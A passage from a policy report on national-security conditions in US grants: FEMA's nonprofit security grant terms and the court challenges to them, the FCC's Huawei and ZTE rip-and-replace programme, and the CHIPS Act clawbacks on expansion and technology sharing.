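| 2024 | 7,584 | 3,288 | 43% |
| 2025, forwarded to FEMA | About 6,000 | About 1,600 | 27% |
| 2025, received by the states | More than 8,000 | About 1,600 | 20% |

FEMA first announced that it had received 6,000 applications for 2025, which would be about 21 percent fewer than in 2024. Jewish Insider's *FEMA approves only 27% of 2025 Nonprofit Security Grant applications* treated this as a moderate dip. A FEMA spokesperson then explained that the states had received more than 8,000 applications and forwarded 6,000 of them. Jewish Insider's *Nonprofit groups requested more than $1.3 billion in security aid in 2025* therefore reported the highest total in recent memory, at least 5 percent above 2024.

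The number of applications rose in 2025 if the 7,584 counted for 2024 were all those that states received, but fell if they were only those that reached FEMA. Neither article makes clear which FEMA counted. The 2025 rules don't resolve the question. States had to recommend applications worth 150 percent of their allocation and also send FEMA the ones they rejected, so the number they received and the number that reached FEMA should in principle have been close.

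The terms could have deterred some applicants even if applications clearly rose. Suppose that fear of attacks would have brought in 9,000 applications in 2025, but the terms put off 900 of them. The states would have received 8,100, still about 7 percent more than in 2024. If only 100 congregations refused the terms, the total would fall by about 1 percent, too little to notice among such large yearly changes.

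The slowdown in growth is weak evidence of deterrence. Applications rose by 52 percent in 2023 and 44 percent in 2024. Another 44 percent rise would have taken them to about 10,900 in 2025. But growth that fast had to slow eventually, and many organisations already had money from earlier rounds. In 2025 the administration also distributed $220 million in supplementary funds, which may have met some of the demand.

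Figures for 2026 would be hard to compare with any of these. That round closed on 24 July, days before FEMA announced the 2025 awards, so organisations had to decide whether to reapply without knowing whether they had won a 2025 grant. A better test would be to follow organisations that applied in 2024 and see which stopped applying, and whether congregations with refugee or diversity programmes stopped more often than similar ones without. The test should also include a count of organisations that won a grant and then declined it.

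Organisations asked for about five times the available money in 2025, so when one synagogue refuses a grant, its share can go to the next organisation on the state's list. The number of protected buildings may hardly change, but the people in the synagogue that refused are left without the added protection. A congregation known for helping refugees may also face more threats because of that work.

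### Legal limits on what funders can demand

A private recipient's main constitutional protection comes from the 2013 health-grant case, *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International*. The Supreme Court ruled that the government may generally set conditions that define what a programme pays for, but may not use the money to control a recipient's speech outside the programme.

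Under that test, the promise not to publicise immigration operations looks vulnerable, because it restricts speech outside the funded security work, such as a rabbi warning congregants about a raid. The diversity certification would be harder to challenge, because it concerns programmes that already break the law. A recipient could reply that "advance or promote" covers speech, and that fear of the penalty will make it abandon lawful programmes too. The ban on helping illegal immigrants mostly restricts conduct, such as running a food bank that serves them, which the 2013 decision protects less than speech.

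In *Illinois v. FEMA*, twenty states and the District of Columbia argued that the immigration terms were unclear, unrelated to the purpose of the grants and coercive. On 24 September 2025 Judge William Smith ruled for them on all three grounds, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog. The Supreme Court has never struck down a condition for being unrelated to a grant's purpose. Smith objected that DHS had put the same terms on every grant regardless of its purpose, so that they "lack the necessary tailoring", according to OurSentinel's *Judge rules Illinois cannot be denied federal emergency funds* (2025).

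The judge also found that DHS had adopted the terms through a "wholly under-reasoned and arbitrary process", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Immigration Conditions on Disaster Funds Blocked by Judge* (2025). This second ground matters to private organisations because recipients other than states can use it. It comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside badly reasoned agency decisions.

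The order permanently barred DHS from enforcing the terms against the states that had sued. The states soon complained that DHS was still attaching the terms. In October Smith granted their motion to enforce the judgment and accused the administration of trying to "bully" states into accepting the terms, according to Ocean State Media's *Judge accuses Homeland Security of bullying states into accepting conditions*. DHS replied in a memo that the ruling covered only those 21 jurisdictions and that it would restore the terms if it won on appeal. Oregon Department of Justice's *DHS Terms and Conditions*, which tracks the case, links to an appellate docket, so the September ruling may not be final.

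A funder that can no longer impose a condition can try to get the same result by changing who gets the money. Eleven states and the District of Columbia sued in September 2025 over cuts to their counterterrorism grants, which they said were punishment for refusing to help with immigration enforcement. In December, Judge Mary McElroy ruled that FEMA had acted unlawfully, according to Bloomberg Government's *FEMA Unlawfully Froze Funds for Sanctuary States, Judge Says* (2025). She wrote that the government had based the cuts on its "political whims".

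Court orders have also made the terms differ between recipients. The 2026 notice suspends the diversity term only for awards to the local governments that won injunctions in three other cases, so the suspension does not cover a synagogue in the same city. If a higher court lifts an injunction, the term takes effect immediately, and a plaintiff could then be bound by a term that did not apply when it took the money.

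On 28 September 2026 another federal judge, Amir Ali, ruled against FEMA on a narrower ground. FEMA had planned to withhold 20 percent of certain counterterrorism grants from places that refused to change how they run elections, for example by checking voters' citizenship against a federal database and using hand-marked paper ballots. Cities and counties in Ohio, Texas and Tennessee sued. Klasfeld (2026) reports in *Trump can't hold terror funds 'hostage' to coerce election reforms* that Ali held that Congress had authorised the grants to help places prepare for and respond to terrorism, and had not authorised these election reforms. Klasfeld wrote the day after the ruling, so the article does not cover the outcome of any appeal.

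The case concerned the Homeland Security Grant Program, a separate programme for states and cities, so it does not remove any term from the nonprofit grants. But a synagogue could use the same reasoning to argue that Congress created the nonprofit programme to protect recipients from attack and never authorised FEMA to police their other activities. It would not have to prove coercion, which private recipients struggle to do, or show that the condition restricts its speech. The diversity certification would be harder to challenge this way than the election terms, because it refers to laws that Congress passed.

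A lawsuit would probably take too long to help with a single application. The states in *Illinois v. FEMA* waited more than four months for a ruling, while the 2026 application period lasted 30 days. A congregation therefore has to decide whether to apply before it knows which terms a court will uphold.

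## Paying telecom carriers to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, pays smaller US telephone and internet carriers to remove, dispose of and replace equipment made by two Chinese companies, Huawei and ZTE. It does so through the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program, usually known as "rip and replace". The programme's conditions mostly concern the security work itself, unlike the immigration and diversity terms that put off some synagogues. The main difficulty has been money, because for almost three years the FCC required carriers to do the whole job but offered them 39.5 percent of the cost.

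The U.S. Code's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program* allows carriers with up to 10 million customers to take part and gives priority to those with no more than 2 million.

A carrier that declines a grant to replace its equipment is still subject to a separate FCC rule. The rule bars carriers from using money from the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet service, to buy or maintain equipment from companies that pose a national security threat. A rural carrier that depends on this subsidy therefore has a reason to replace its Huawei equipment even without a grant.

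### How the money arrived

Congress first provided $1.9 billion, but the FCC approved cost estimates totaling $4.98 billion, according to its progress report to Congress, *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). The FCC divided the money among the priority carriers and turned down Level 3 Communications, which was not in that group, for lack of funds.

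| Date | Funding |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | Congress provides $1.9 billion |
| July 2022 | The FCC gives each priority carrier 39.5 percent of its approved costs |
| December 2024 | Congress lets the FCC borrow up to $3.08 billion from the Treasury |
| March 2025 | The FCC borrows the full amount |
| April 2025 | The FCC raises active priority carriers to 100 percent and gives Level 3 the remainder, 29.79 percent of its approved costs |
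| September 2026 | The FCC announces that it has repaid the loan |

The repayment came from a June 2026 auction of radio frequencies, which raised $3.572 billion in winning bids, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026).

### From the first estimate to the last inspection

Suppose a rural carrier has Huawei radios on 40 towers and replacing them would cost $10 million. In its application, the carrier identifies the equipment and gives a plan, a timetable and a cost estimate. It can take its prices from the FCC's catalogue of typical costs. If it uses its own figures, it must supply supporting documents and certify that it made the estimate in good faith.

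The carrier must also promise not to buy or lease any more listed equipment, even with its own money. This duty extends beyond the funded project because a carrier could otherwise use public money to remove listed equipment from one tower and its own money to put Huawei radios on another. If the government later takes an item off the list, the carrier may return the money and drop the work, or keep the money and finish, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 47, §1603*.

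The FCC pays carriers against invoices. Its staff and the accounting firm Ernst & Young check whether each cost is normal for this kind of replacement, how the price compares with alternatives, and whether the new equipment does the same job as the old. These checks make it harder for a carrier to use the grant for an unrelated upgrade. Carriers had submitted 57,743 claims by 29 May 2026. Reviews took about 14 days on average in the first quarter of 2026, roughly half as long as a year earlier. The FCC has classed fewer than one payment in a thousand as improper.

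The carrier has one year from its first payment to finish the work. The FCC can extend the deadline by up to six months if the delay is not the carrier's fault. Every 90 days the carrier must report its progress and any problems, including whether it can get replacement equipment. This duty starts when the FCC approves the application, even if no money has arrived. Twice a year the carrier must also account for what it has spent, removed and bought. The FCC publishes both kinds of report but withholds confidential information.

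The carrier must dispose of the old radios so that other carriers cannot use them, and keep proof. If it follows the FCC's published best practices, the FCC will accept its method, according to the *Enforcement Bureau and Wireline Competition Bureau Joint Enforcement Advisory for Rip-and-Replace Program* (2026). If it uses another method, the FCC may later reject it. The published practices reduce R, the expected repayment or penalty in the participation inequality, because the carrier knows in advance what the FCC will accept.

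Most priority carriers had a deadline of 8 May 2026. For a carrier without an extension, the last steps were as follows, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients of the Necessary Steps* (2026):

- By 8 May, finish the physical work. The FCC does not pay for removal or replacement work done later.
- By 18 May, certify that the work is complete. A carrier that is still meeting some requirements can say so and has 60 more days to certify that it has finished.
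- By 5 September, submit the last invoices, or ask for up to 120 more days.
- By 4 November, file a final spending report and then ask to close out the grant.

Every carrier also receives at least one site visit, usually during close-out. The carrier must let inspectors in and allow its suppliers to give them confidential information about the project. It must also keep its records for at least ten years after the last payment. The general federal grant rules require only three years after the final financial report.

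A carrier that breaks the rules, or the commitments in its application, gets notice and a chance to fix the violation. If it doesn't fix it, it must repay everything it received from the programme, according to FindLaw. The FCC must also exclude it from the programme and refer it to law enforcement. The FCC may also bar it from other schemes, including the Universal Service Fund, and losing that subsidy could be worse for a rural carrier than repaying the grant.

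### The whole job for part of the money

In 2022 our carrier would have received $3.95 million towards its $10 million project and paid the other $6.05 million itself. Suppose it values the newer radios at $3 million and expects to spend $300,000 on compliance. It would then gain $2.7 million if the FCC funded the whole project, but lose $3.35 million at 39.5 percent. The FCC would have to pay at least 73 percent of the cost for the carrier to break even.

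The carrier also can't do only 39.5 percent of the work. If it spent the $3.95 million clearing 16 towers and then ran out of money, it would break its commitment to clear all 40, and the FCC could demand the whole sum back. It might do better to leave every tower as it is and hope that Congress adds more money.

A funder without enough money for every carrier could let each one clear its most sensitive sites first, perhaps those near military bases, and treat that as meeting its obligations in full until more money arrived. It could also pay some carriers' full costs and make the others wait. Either approach would remove some equipment, but a partly cleared network might still give an attacker a way in.

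Level 3 now faces the same problem. It receives $2.98 million for every $10 million of approved costs and must find the other $7.02 million, but it still has to complete all the work in its applications. The FCC granted those applications in April 2025, and Level 3 received its first payment on 27 May 2026, so it had thirteen months to plan before its one-year term began. Its deadline is 27 May 2027. If Level 3 had intended to replace the equipment anyway, the grant is a 30 percent discount and could easily justify the paperwork. Otherwise, accepting the grant makes sense only if the replacement is worth to the company at least 70 percent of what it costs.

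Carriers told the FCC from the start that the shortfall might prevent them from starting or finishing the work. When Congress authorised the loan, FCC Commissioner Starks said in *Commissioner Starks Statement Applauding Rip and Replace Appropriation* that "we couldn't finish the job" without full funding. Yet by 29 May 2026 the FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, less than the $1.9 billion Congress provided in 2020. This could mean that carriers held back from projects they couldn't afford to complete. Some of the gap must also come from invoices that carriers hadn't yet submitted, since they still had more than three months to do so.

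### Who finished and who needed more time

By 15 June 2026, carriers had certified that they had finished the work for 53 of the 126 priority applications (42 percent) and had completed the close-out process for only 12. One company can have several applications.

Carriers had finished the work for 21 percent of applications by December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Telecommunications Providers Struggle to Meet May Rip-and-Replace Deadline* (2026), so the share roughly doubled in six months. Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) compares the 53 completions with 13 in December, which would mean that completions had quadrupled, but the 13 appears to be the number of close-outs that carriers had begun. Full funding and the approaching deadline could each explain the increase, but their effects are hard to separate because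 the FCC started the one-year clock with the first payment from the new money.

The FCC's June report doesn't give the number of carriers that applied, withdrew or missed the deadline without an extension. It says most of those still working had extensions and the rest had reported finishing. So the programme's completion record can't show how many carriers withdrew or never applied because the payments were partial.

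The FCC gave 26 companies extensions on 1 May and said it expected that no more would be needed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026). It granted four more in June. It granted another 14 in October, according to Mathur-Ashton's *FCC OKs 14 More 'Rip And Replace' Extensions* (2026).

In March, the FCC refused two extension requests. The Waxahachie school district in Texas blamed a worldwide shortage of computer memory but didn't explain how this had stopped the work. WorldCell Solutions gave only a general account of problems with suppliers, software and hardware, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Rejects Rip-And-Replace Extension Requests* (2026). WorldCell had already received an extension in 2023. Both could apply again with better evidence.

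Half of the 26 companies blamed supply problems, seven blamed permits and three blamed the weather. One had to relocate a migratory bird's nest from a pole. Another, in Alaska, had to bring materials by barge and then fly them to its sites by helicopter. The progress reports that carriers filed around the end of March give a similar picture:

| Problem | Share of carriers reporting it, December 2025 report | Share, June 2026 report |
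|---|---:|---:|
| Getting replacement equipment | 17% | 35% |
| Labour shortages | 9% | 15% |
| Weather | 4% | 15% |

About 11 percent also reported trouble with permits or access to sites in the later round. Carriers knew the FCC would extend the deadline only for delays outside their control, so they had a reason to emphasise such problems as May approached. Some of the increase may still be real. The Competitive Carriers Association, a trade group, said data-centre construction was drawing away skilled workers.

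The FCC's checks caused some of the delays. Eltopia Communications said a late reimbursement was holding up a shipment of new equipment (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*). Other companies blamed payment holds during audits. A carrier with little cash can therefore miss its completion deadline because the FCC is checking its invoices.

Carriers have also objected to the cost of the paperwork. Summit Ridge Group, a consulting firm that works with several of them, argued that four months was too short for the close-out documents and that the programme should pay for outside help. Consultants would benefit from such payments, but a small carrier may have no staff able to assemble ten-year records for thousands of parts.

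The FCC warned in March that extensions would be hard to get, but enforcing the deadline strictly would undermine its goal of getting the equipment removed. If a carrier has cleared 32 of its 40 towers, refusing it more time ends payment for the last eight, which may leave the Huawei radios in place and could leave rural customers without service. Carriers presumably understand this, so the deadline puts less pressure on them. The FCC therefore requires a carrier that gets an extension to give a detailed timeline and explain in later reports how it is fixing the cause of the delay.

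### Missing equipment and refused inspections

Texas 10, a broadband company, certified that it had removed, replaced and disposed of all its listed equipment, but it had lost some of the equipment and couldn't confirm what had happened to it. It also hadn't installed replacements, and it expected to wind down its business by the end of 2026. It had not claimed money for removing the lost equipment, and when the FCC asked, it cooperated and offered to correct its certification. The company agreed to pay $10,000, according to the FCC's *In the Matter of Texas 10, LLC* (2026). Utah Broadband agreed to pay $11,000 after admitting that it could not confirm it had properly destroyed its old equipment, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*.

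The Texas 10 case was fairly simple because carriers must state on the final form whether they have "fully completed" removal, replacement and disposal, and Texas 10 had no reasonable basis for answering yes. The form for regular progress reports was much looser. In the version that Utah Broadband used in January 2023, published by the FCC (2023), a carrier could answer yes if it had disposed of everything or was "in the process of" doing so, whether it had cleared one tower or all 40. A separate question about the percentage completed partly made up for this vagueness.

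In November 2025, Stealth Communications, a New York internet provider, let inspectors into four of the six sites they had come to check. According to the company's records, the other two held 67 pieces of listed equipment and 81 replacements. The FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty in May 2026 in its *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2026). Stealth had by then received $38.0 million from the programme. The public version of the notice omits the company's explanation, and the FCC said it couldn't confirm what Stealth had told it.

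The proposed penalty is less than 0.04 percent of what Stealth received. A carrier that had kept a large sum without doing the work would willingly pay that to keep inspectors out. The threat of full repayment is a far stronger deterrent, but only if carriers believe that the FCC would carry it out. The FCC also can't infer much about the two closed sites from the four open ones, because a carrier with something to hide would choose which sites to close.

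### Why removal is easier to verify

An inspector with a list of 67 Huawei parts can visit the site and check whether they are still there. The result doesn't depend on anyone's view of what counts as "reasonable" security, and the inspector doesn't need to read the carrier's customer data or learn how it defends the rest of its network. The carrier also knows when it has finished the work. It is therefore less likely to breach the grant's conditions by accident, and it gives up less confidentiality. Concerns about either can make a firm refuse a grant.

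A single inspection can also confirm a lasting change, because a carrier that has removed a Huawei or ZTE radio would have to obtain and install another to reverse it, which the ban on new purchases forbids. By contrast, a company can turn off a second login step the day after an audit.

Disposal is harder to check than removal because an empty rack looks the same whether the carrier crushed the old radio, lost it or sold it. The FCC therefore has to rely on records of destruction. The starting inventory is also a weak point because the carrier supplies it. If a carrier forgot to list a radio in a storage cabinet on its application, an inspector working only from the application would not look for it.

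The work the FCC pays for also doesn't make a network fully secure. Removing Huawei equipment eliminates one possible route for spying or sabotage, but an attacker who steals an administrator's password can still get into a network built entirely from approved equipment. The final inspection might not reveal that weakness, because it is meant to confirm that the carrier used the money properly and destroyed the old equipment.

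## The CHIPS Act's national-security guardrails and clawbacks

The CHIPS Act of 2022 gave the US Commerce Department $39 billion to help companies build and expand chip factories in the United States. Although the money was not for security hardening, it went to some of the world's largest technology companies, and Commerce attached unusually detailed national-security conditions that apply far beyond the funded sites.

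The guardrails restrict what a recipient can do in countries such as China. The Expansion Clawback limits building or enlarging chip factories there, and the Technology Clawback limits sharing technology. The Act calls them clawbacks because a company that breaks either one may have to repay its whole award.

Congress did not want a company to take federal money for a factory in Arizona and spend what it saved on a factory in China. The argument that money is interchangeable is much stronger here than for synagogues, because a large chipmaker builds factories in several countries at once.

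*Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) sets out the detailed rules. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the programme, used that title for a proposal in March, a final rule in September and an amendment in December.

### Building chip factories abroad

For ten years after its award, a recipient may not make a "significant transaction" that materially expands chip manufacturing capacity in a country of concern. The ban also covers its affiliated group, which generally means companies linked by at least 80 percent ownership. The ban remains in the regulations, according to eCFR's *Prohibition on certain expansion transactions*.

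The countries of concern are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. China matters most commercially. It accounts for about a third of all chip sales and a fifth of the world's capacity for making chips on silicon wafers, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), a trade group.

A company materially expands its capacity if it builds a new plant of any size, or if it adds a cleanroom (the filtered space where chips are made), a production line or other physical space that raises an existing plant's capacity by more than 5 percent. Several small additions count together. The company's agreement with Commerce records the starting capacity, which for most chip plants is the number of wafers they can start processing in a year.

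There are two exceptions, both for older, or "legacy", chips. Processors and other logic chips count as legacy if they are from the 28-nanometre generation or older, and memory chips have separate limits. Some chips never count as legacy however old their technology, including those hardened against radiation or designed for quantum computing.

The first exception covers existing plants that make legacy chips. A plant loses it if new space or production lines raise its capacity by 10 percent or more over the life of the agreement, unless the agreement provides for the expansion.

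The second exception covers new and expanded legacy plants that mainly serve the market of a country of concern. At least 85 percent of a plant's output, by value, must end up in final products used there. For example, a chip in a car driven in Shanghai counts towards the 85 percent, but a chip in a washing machine exported from China to France does not.

### A plant in China, with numbers

Suppose a recipient of a $1 billion award has a plant in China that makes 40-nanometre logic chips, which count as legacy chips. The award agreement records the plant's capacity as 600,000 wafers a year. Assume that each change below costs enough to be a significant transaction and that the agreement makes no special provision for it.

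| Change to the hypothetical plant | New capacity | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| Replaces old machines with faster ones in the same space | 648,000 (+8%) | Allowed, because the plant has no new space or line |
| Adds a small production line | 624,000 (+4%) | Allowed, because the increase is below the 5% limit |
| Adds a larger line instead | 648,000 (+8%) | A material expansion, but allowed at an existing legacy plant |
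| Adds the larger line, then the small one | 672,000 (+12%) | Allowed only if the plant passes the 85% test |
| Builds a separate legacy plant nearby | Any | Allowed only if the new plant passes the 85% test |

If the enlarged plant produces $900 million worth of chips a year, at least $765 million worth must end up in products used in China or another country of concern. If only $700 million worth does, the second production line is a violation.

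Neither exception applies to advanced chips. If the same plant made 14-nanometre chips, the company could still add the small line, but the larger one would be illegal even if every chip stayed in China.

### Notice, mitigation and repayment

The company must tell the Secretary about any planned significant transaction that may involve a material expansion, even if it believes an exception applies. Its chief executive must certify the notice. In our example, the company would have to report the larger line before adding it, even though the rule allows the expansion.

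The Secretary then has 90 days to make an initial decision, but this period pauses while Commerce waits for more information. If the decision goes against the company, it has 14 days to request reconsideration, and the Secretary has 60 days to respond. If the final decision is also against the company, it must abandon the project, and its chief executive must certify within 45 days that it has done so.

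Commerce can also open a review without a notice, for example after a tip from a competitor. It must consult the Defense Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence in every review.

A company that violates the guardrails must normally repay the full award, with interest from the date of the final decision. But the Secretary of Commerce can negotiate a mitigation agreement, which changes the company's terms to reduce the security risk, and can waive some or all of the repayment if the company complies. In our example, the company might keep its $1 billion by agreeing to remove the second line and let Commerce verify the removal. If it broke that agreement, Commerce could demand the full sum.

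The clawback is limited to the money a company has received, without the multiplied damages of the False Claims Act. A company that has received $300 million of a $1 billion award can lose only that $300 million through the clawback, although it would presumably also lose the remaining payments. Commerce can suspend payments once it initially finds a violation. It will keep this leverage for years because it pays as companies complete agreed stages of their projects, and the last stage is due in 2033, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026).

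A company might be tempted to expand in China and repay the award if the expansion were worth much more. The order to abandon the project is meant to prevent this. The clawback also does not rule out other civil or criminal penalties.

### Sharing technology

The technology clawback bars a recipient from knowingly doing joint research with a "foreign entity of concern", or licensing technology to or from one, if the technology involved raises national security concerns. The restriction lasts for the term of the award, which may be more or less than ten years.

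Joint research means any research and development that two or more parties carry out together. Licensing means a contract that makes one party's trade secrets or know-how available to another. The restricted technologies include chips that can never count as legacy and many electronic items already subject to US export controls.

Foreign entities of concern include companies on any of several US sanctions and export lists. They also include any company based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and any foreign company in which those countries' governments, companies or residents together hold at least 25 percent of the votes, shares or board seats. Individuals count only while they are in one of the four countries, so a Chinese engineer working lawfully in South Korea does not count, but an Iranian engineer working in Russia does.

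A recipient can't develop silicon photonic chips, which carry data as light, with a German company if one Chinese firm owns 15 percent of that company and another owns 12 percent. Together the two firms hold 27 percent, which is above the 25 percent at which the German company becomes a foreign entity of concern.

The word "knowingly" protects a recipient that checked properly and was deceived about who owned its partner, but not one that suspected the truth and avoided asking. NIST defines knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and investigators can infer that awareness if a company deliberately ignored the facts.

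Research and licensing can continue if they began before the Secretary of Commerce identified the technology as a concern. The company must list them in its agreement, so it cannot later present a new project as an old one. Commerce can still refuse to fund a company because of its existing projects, or require it to end one as a condition of the award.

Commerce has less room for leniency under the technology clawback than under the expansion clawback. Under the Act, the Secretary "shall recover the full amount" if a recipient breaks the technology ban, so Commerce decided it couldn't offer mitigation. For an award the size of Samsung's, about $4.7 billion, each percentage point of violation risk adds about $47 million to the expected cost of taking the money.

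The Act's technology ban names only the recipient, so a corporation could have put the award in one subsidiary and worked with a Chinese partner through another. Commerce closed this gap by adding its own conditions to each agreement. Because these conditions come from Commerce and not from the Act, the Secretary can choose a lighter remedy than full repayment when the recipient's parent company, rather than the recipient itself, does the forbidden research.

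### What companies objected to

Commerce received 27 submissions on the March proposal, mostly from companies and trade associations. Commenters generally supported the guardrails' aims but argued that the definitions would interfere with ordinary business.

One dispute was about how to measure growth. Under NIST's March proposal, both new equipment and new space counted towards the 5 percent limit. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that new machines usually process more wafers than the ones they replace, and that the older models may no longer be on sale. A company could therefore have broken the rule by keeping its factory up to date, since gains of 0.5 percent a year from new machines would take a plant past 5 percent within ten years.

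The association proposed measuring cleanrooms and production lines instead, and argued that these are also "easier to identify". Commerce largely agreed. An inspector can see a new cleanroom, while a plant's output rises and falls with demand. But a company can now raise its output in China by more than 5 percent by using better machines in the same space. Export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chipmaking machines to China, have to limit that growth.

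| Subject | March 2023 proposal | September 2023 final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarging a plant | More than 5% through new space or equipment | More than 5% through a new cleanroom, line or other space |
| Significant transaction | $100,000, adding up all deals during the agreement | Each company's agreement sets the threshold |
| Legacy plant loses its exception | An added line, or a 10% rise by any means | A 10% rise from a new line or space |
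| Patent licences | Restricted | Allowed |
| Work on industry standards | No exception | Allowed |
| Research within one corporate group | No exception | Allowed |
| Existing joint research | Commerce asked for comments | Allowed if the agreement lists it |

Commerce dropped patents from the technology clawback because patents are already public. It allowed work on industry standards because Chinese companies belong to the bodies that write them, and American companies would otherwise have had to withdraw from those bodies. It also added exceptions for customer support and for sending designs to an outside factory for manufacture or packaging. None of these changes weakened security much, since the original wording had mostly covered routine work by accident.

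Commerce also refused to exempt research based on published information, because a joint project could still improve on what was published. It would not let equipment makers test new chemicals with Chinese suppliers, saying this could help China make advanced chips for its military. Some companies wanted the technology ban to match existing export controls, but Commerce replied that companies taking public money should accept stricter limits than everyone else.

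Commerce also kept the 10 percent limit on expanding legacy plants. The association argued that Congress had exempted existing plants without mentioning renovations, and asked Commerce to raise the limit to 15 percent if it kept one. Commerce answered that without a limit, a company could avoid the ban by greatly enlarging an old plant instead of building a new one. This is a good reason to have a limit, but it doesn't show that 10 percent is better than 15.

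The association had more success with its complaint about the starting capacity. Suppose a company designed a plant for 600,000 wafers a year but has installed equipment for only 450,000 when it signs. If the agreement records 450,000, installing the remaining planned equipment would count as a 33 percent expansion. The final rule allows, but doesn't require, Commerce to record an unfinished plant's planned capacity or a lower figure. A company with a half-built plant in China therefore had to settle that figure before signing.

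### The 85 percent test

The 85 percent test was probably the hardest condition for a company to be sure of meeting. Commenters argued that "predominately" normally means more than half, or at most 70 percent. Commerce pointed to a 2010 banking law in which Congress defined a similar phrase as 85 percent. That shows 85 percent is a possible meaning, but Congress did not put the number in the CHIPS Act.

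Commerce's policy argument was stronger. It feared that a lower threshold would let subsidised companies add to a flood of cheap Chinese-made chips, drive American producers out of business and leave the US military dependent on China.

Chipmakers also said they often don't know where their chips end up. A chipmaker may sell to a distributor, which sells to a manufacturer, which puts the chip in a product and exports it. They asked Commerce to count each chip by where they first shipped it, or at least to protect companies that made honest mistakes. Commerce refused both requests and said companies could develop ways to track their chips.

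A company that misjudges its customers' exports could therefore break the rule unintentionally. The notice procedure reduces this risk, because the company must notify Commerce before it builds and can wait for an answer. But Commerce would be judging a sales forecast, and sales might change after the plant opens.

NIST estimated that each notice would take a company two hours to prepare, since the information would be "known and readily available". This seems inconsistent with its acknowledgment that companies might need new systems to trace their chips. NIST also did not estimate what companies would lose by limiting their investments in China, and left applicants to weigh that themselves.

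### The December correction

Commerce accidentally made the definition of material expansion too narrow when rewriting it. The September version referred only to enlarging "an existing facility". Read literally, it would have stopped a recipient from adding a large production line to a plant in China but not from building a new plant next door.

NIST's amendment of 28 December fixed this by adding "any construction of a new facility". Commerce didn't ask for comments again. It argued that everyone had understood the ban to cover new plants, and that some companies had proposed definitions based on new construction.

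The mistake probably did no harm, because the September rule had been in force for only about five weeks and Commerce didn't announce its first final award until September 2024. But it shows that making a condition easier to check can also create a gap in it.

### Profit sharing and business data

Besides the guardrails, companies had to weigh a term the government calls "upside sharing". A recipient of more than $150 million must share some of its profits with the government if the project's cash flow or returns exceed the company's own forecast by more than a set margin.

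Suppose a company forecasts $1 billion of cash flow and agrees to a 20 percent margin. If the project brings in $1.5 billion, the government gets a share of the $300 million above $1.2 billion. The terms can differ between awards.

Profit sharing protects taxpayers from paying for a factory that turns out to be very profitable without their help. But it makes the grant less valuable to the companies that expect to do best. It also gives applicants a reason to forecast high profits, which makes them less likely to have to share. Too high a forecast hurts the applicant, though, because a very profitable project seems to need less public money.

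Commerce needs a company's forecasts and later results to apply this term. The guardrails require further disclosure. The association noted that applicants had to describe their current and future plans in countries of concern. A notice of expansion must also state the plant's current and planned capacity, the types of chips it will make, the technology it will use and who owns each party involved. A company relying on the 85 percent test must explain where its customers' products will be used.

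A competitor could learn from these documents how much a company plans to produce and which customers it depends on. Three submissions on the March proposal contained business secrets, and the submitters had to supply separate public summaries.

Applicants also had to meet other requirements, such as training workers and creating opportunities for small and minority-owned businesses. According to the Congressional Research Service, one applicant complained in 2024 that getting an award had "taken much longer and been more complicated than expected". The Service noted that using fewer criteria could speed up reviews but somewhat weaken accountability and set back Congress's other aims.

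### Who signed

By the end of January 2025, nineteen companies had final awards worth a combined total of up to $36.2 billion in direct funding and loans. The largest went to TSMC, Intel, Micron and Samsung. Two Taiwanese companies, TSMC and GlobalWafers, and two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK hynix, accounted for almost half of the total.

The guardrails mattered more to Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC than to most recipients, because all three already had chip plants in China. The Commerce Department expected the rule to affect fewer than ten companies with plants in countries of concern. A recipient with no such plant and no plans for one pays little beyond legal fees to comply with the expansion clawback.

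It is hard to tell how strongly the Korean and Taiwanese companies objected to the guardrails, because NIST's summary of the comments doesn't name the companies behind each objection or the one foreign government that commented. The Semiconductor Industry Association claimed to represent almost the whole American industry and nearly two-thirds of non-US chip companies, so its objections probably reflected some of theirs.

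According to the Congressional Research Service, Samsung and TSMC complained mainly about delays in funding. In December 2023 Samsung postponed full production at its new factory in Taylor, Texas, from 2024 to 2025, and trade publications reported that it had urged the government to pay faster. A month later TSMC delayed its second Arizona factory by at least a year, citing uncertainty about its award as one reason. Both companies eventually signed award agreements.

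Companies could also read the final guardrails before deciding whether to accept an award. Commerce began accepting applications on 31 March 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *Final Rule from Commerce on National Security Guardrails for CHIPS Act Funding*, only eight days after it proposed the guardrails, so the first applicants had to apply before they knew the final rules. But applying didn't commit them to accepting an award, and the rules were final long before anyone signed one.

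A chipmaker that turned down an award might still face limits on expanding in China. The CHIPS Act created a separate tax credit for building chip factories, originally worth 25 percent of the investment and now 35 percent. The credit comes with a similar ban on expansion in countries of concern and most of the same expansion clawback. Its ten-year restriction starts when the new factory or equipment enters service, so a company that takes both the award and the credit may face restrictions for more than ten years in total.

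The tax credit makes the guardrails look more acceptable than they might be on their own. A company that refuses the grant still faces pressure to comply, much as rural carriers do under the rule that bars them from spending their phone subsidies on Huawei equipment.

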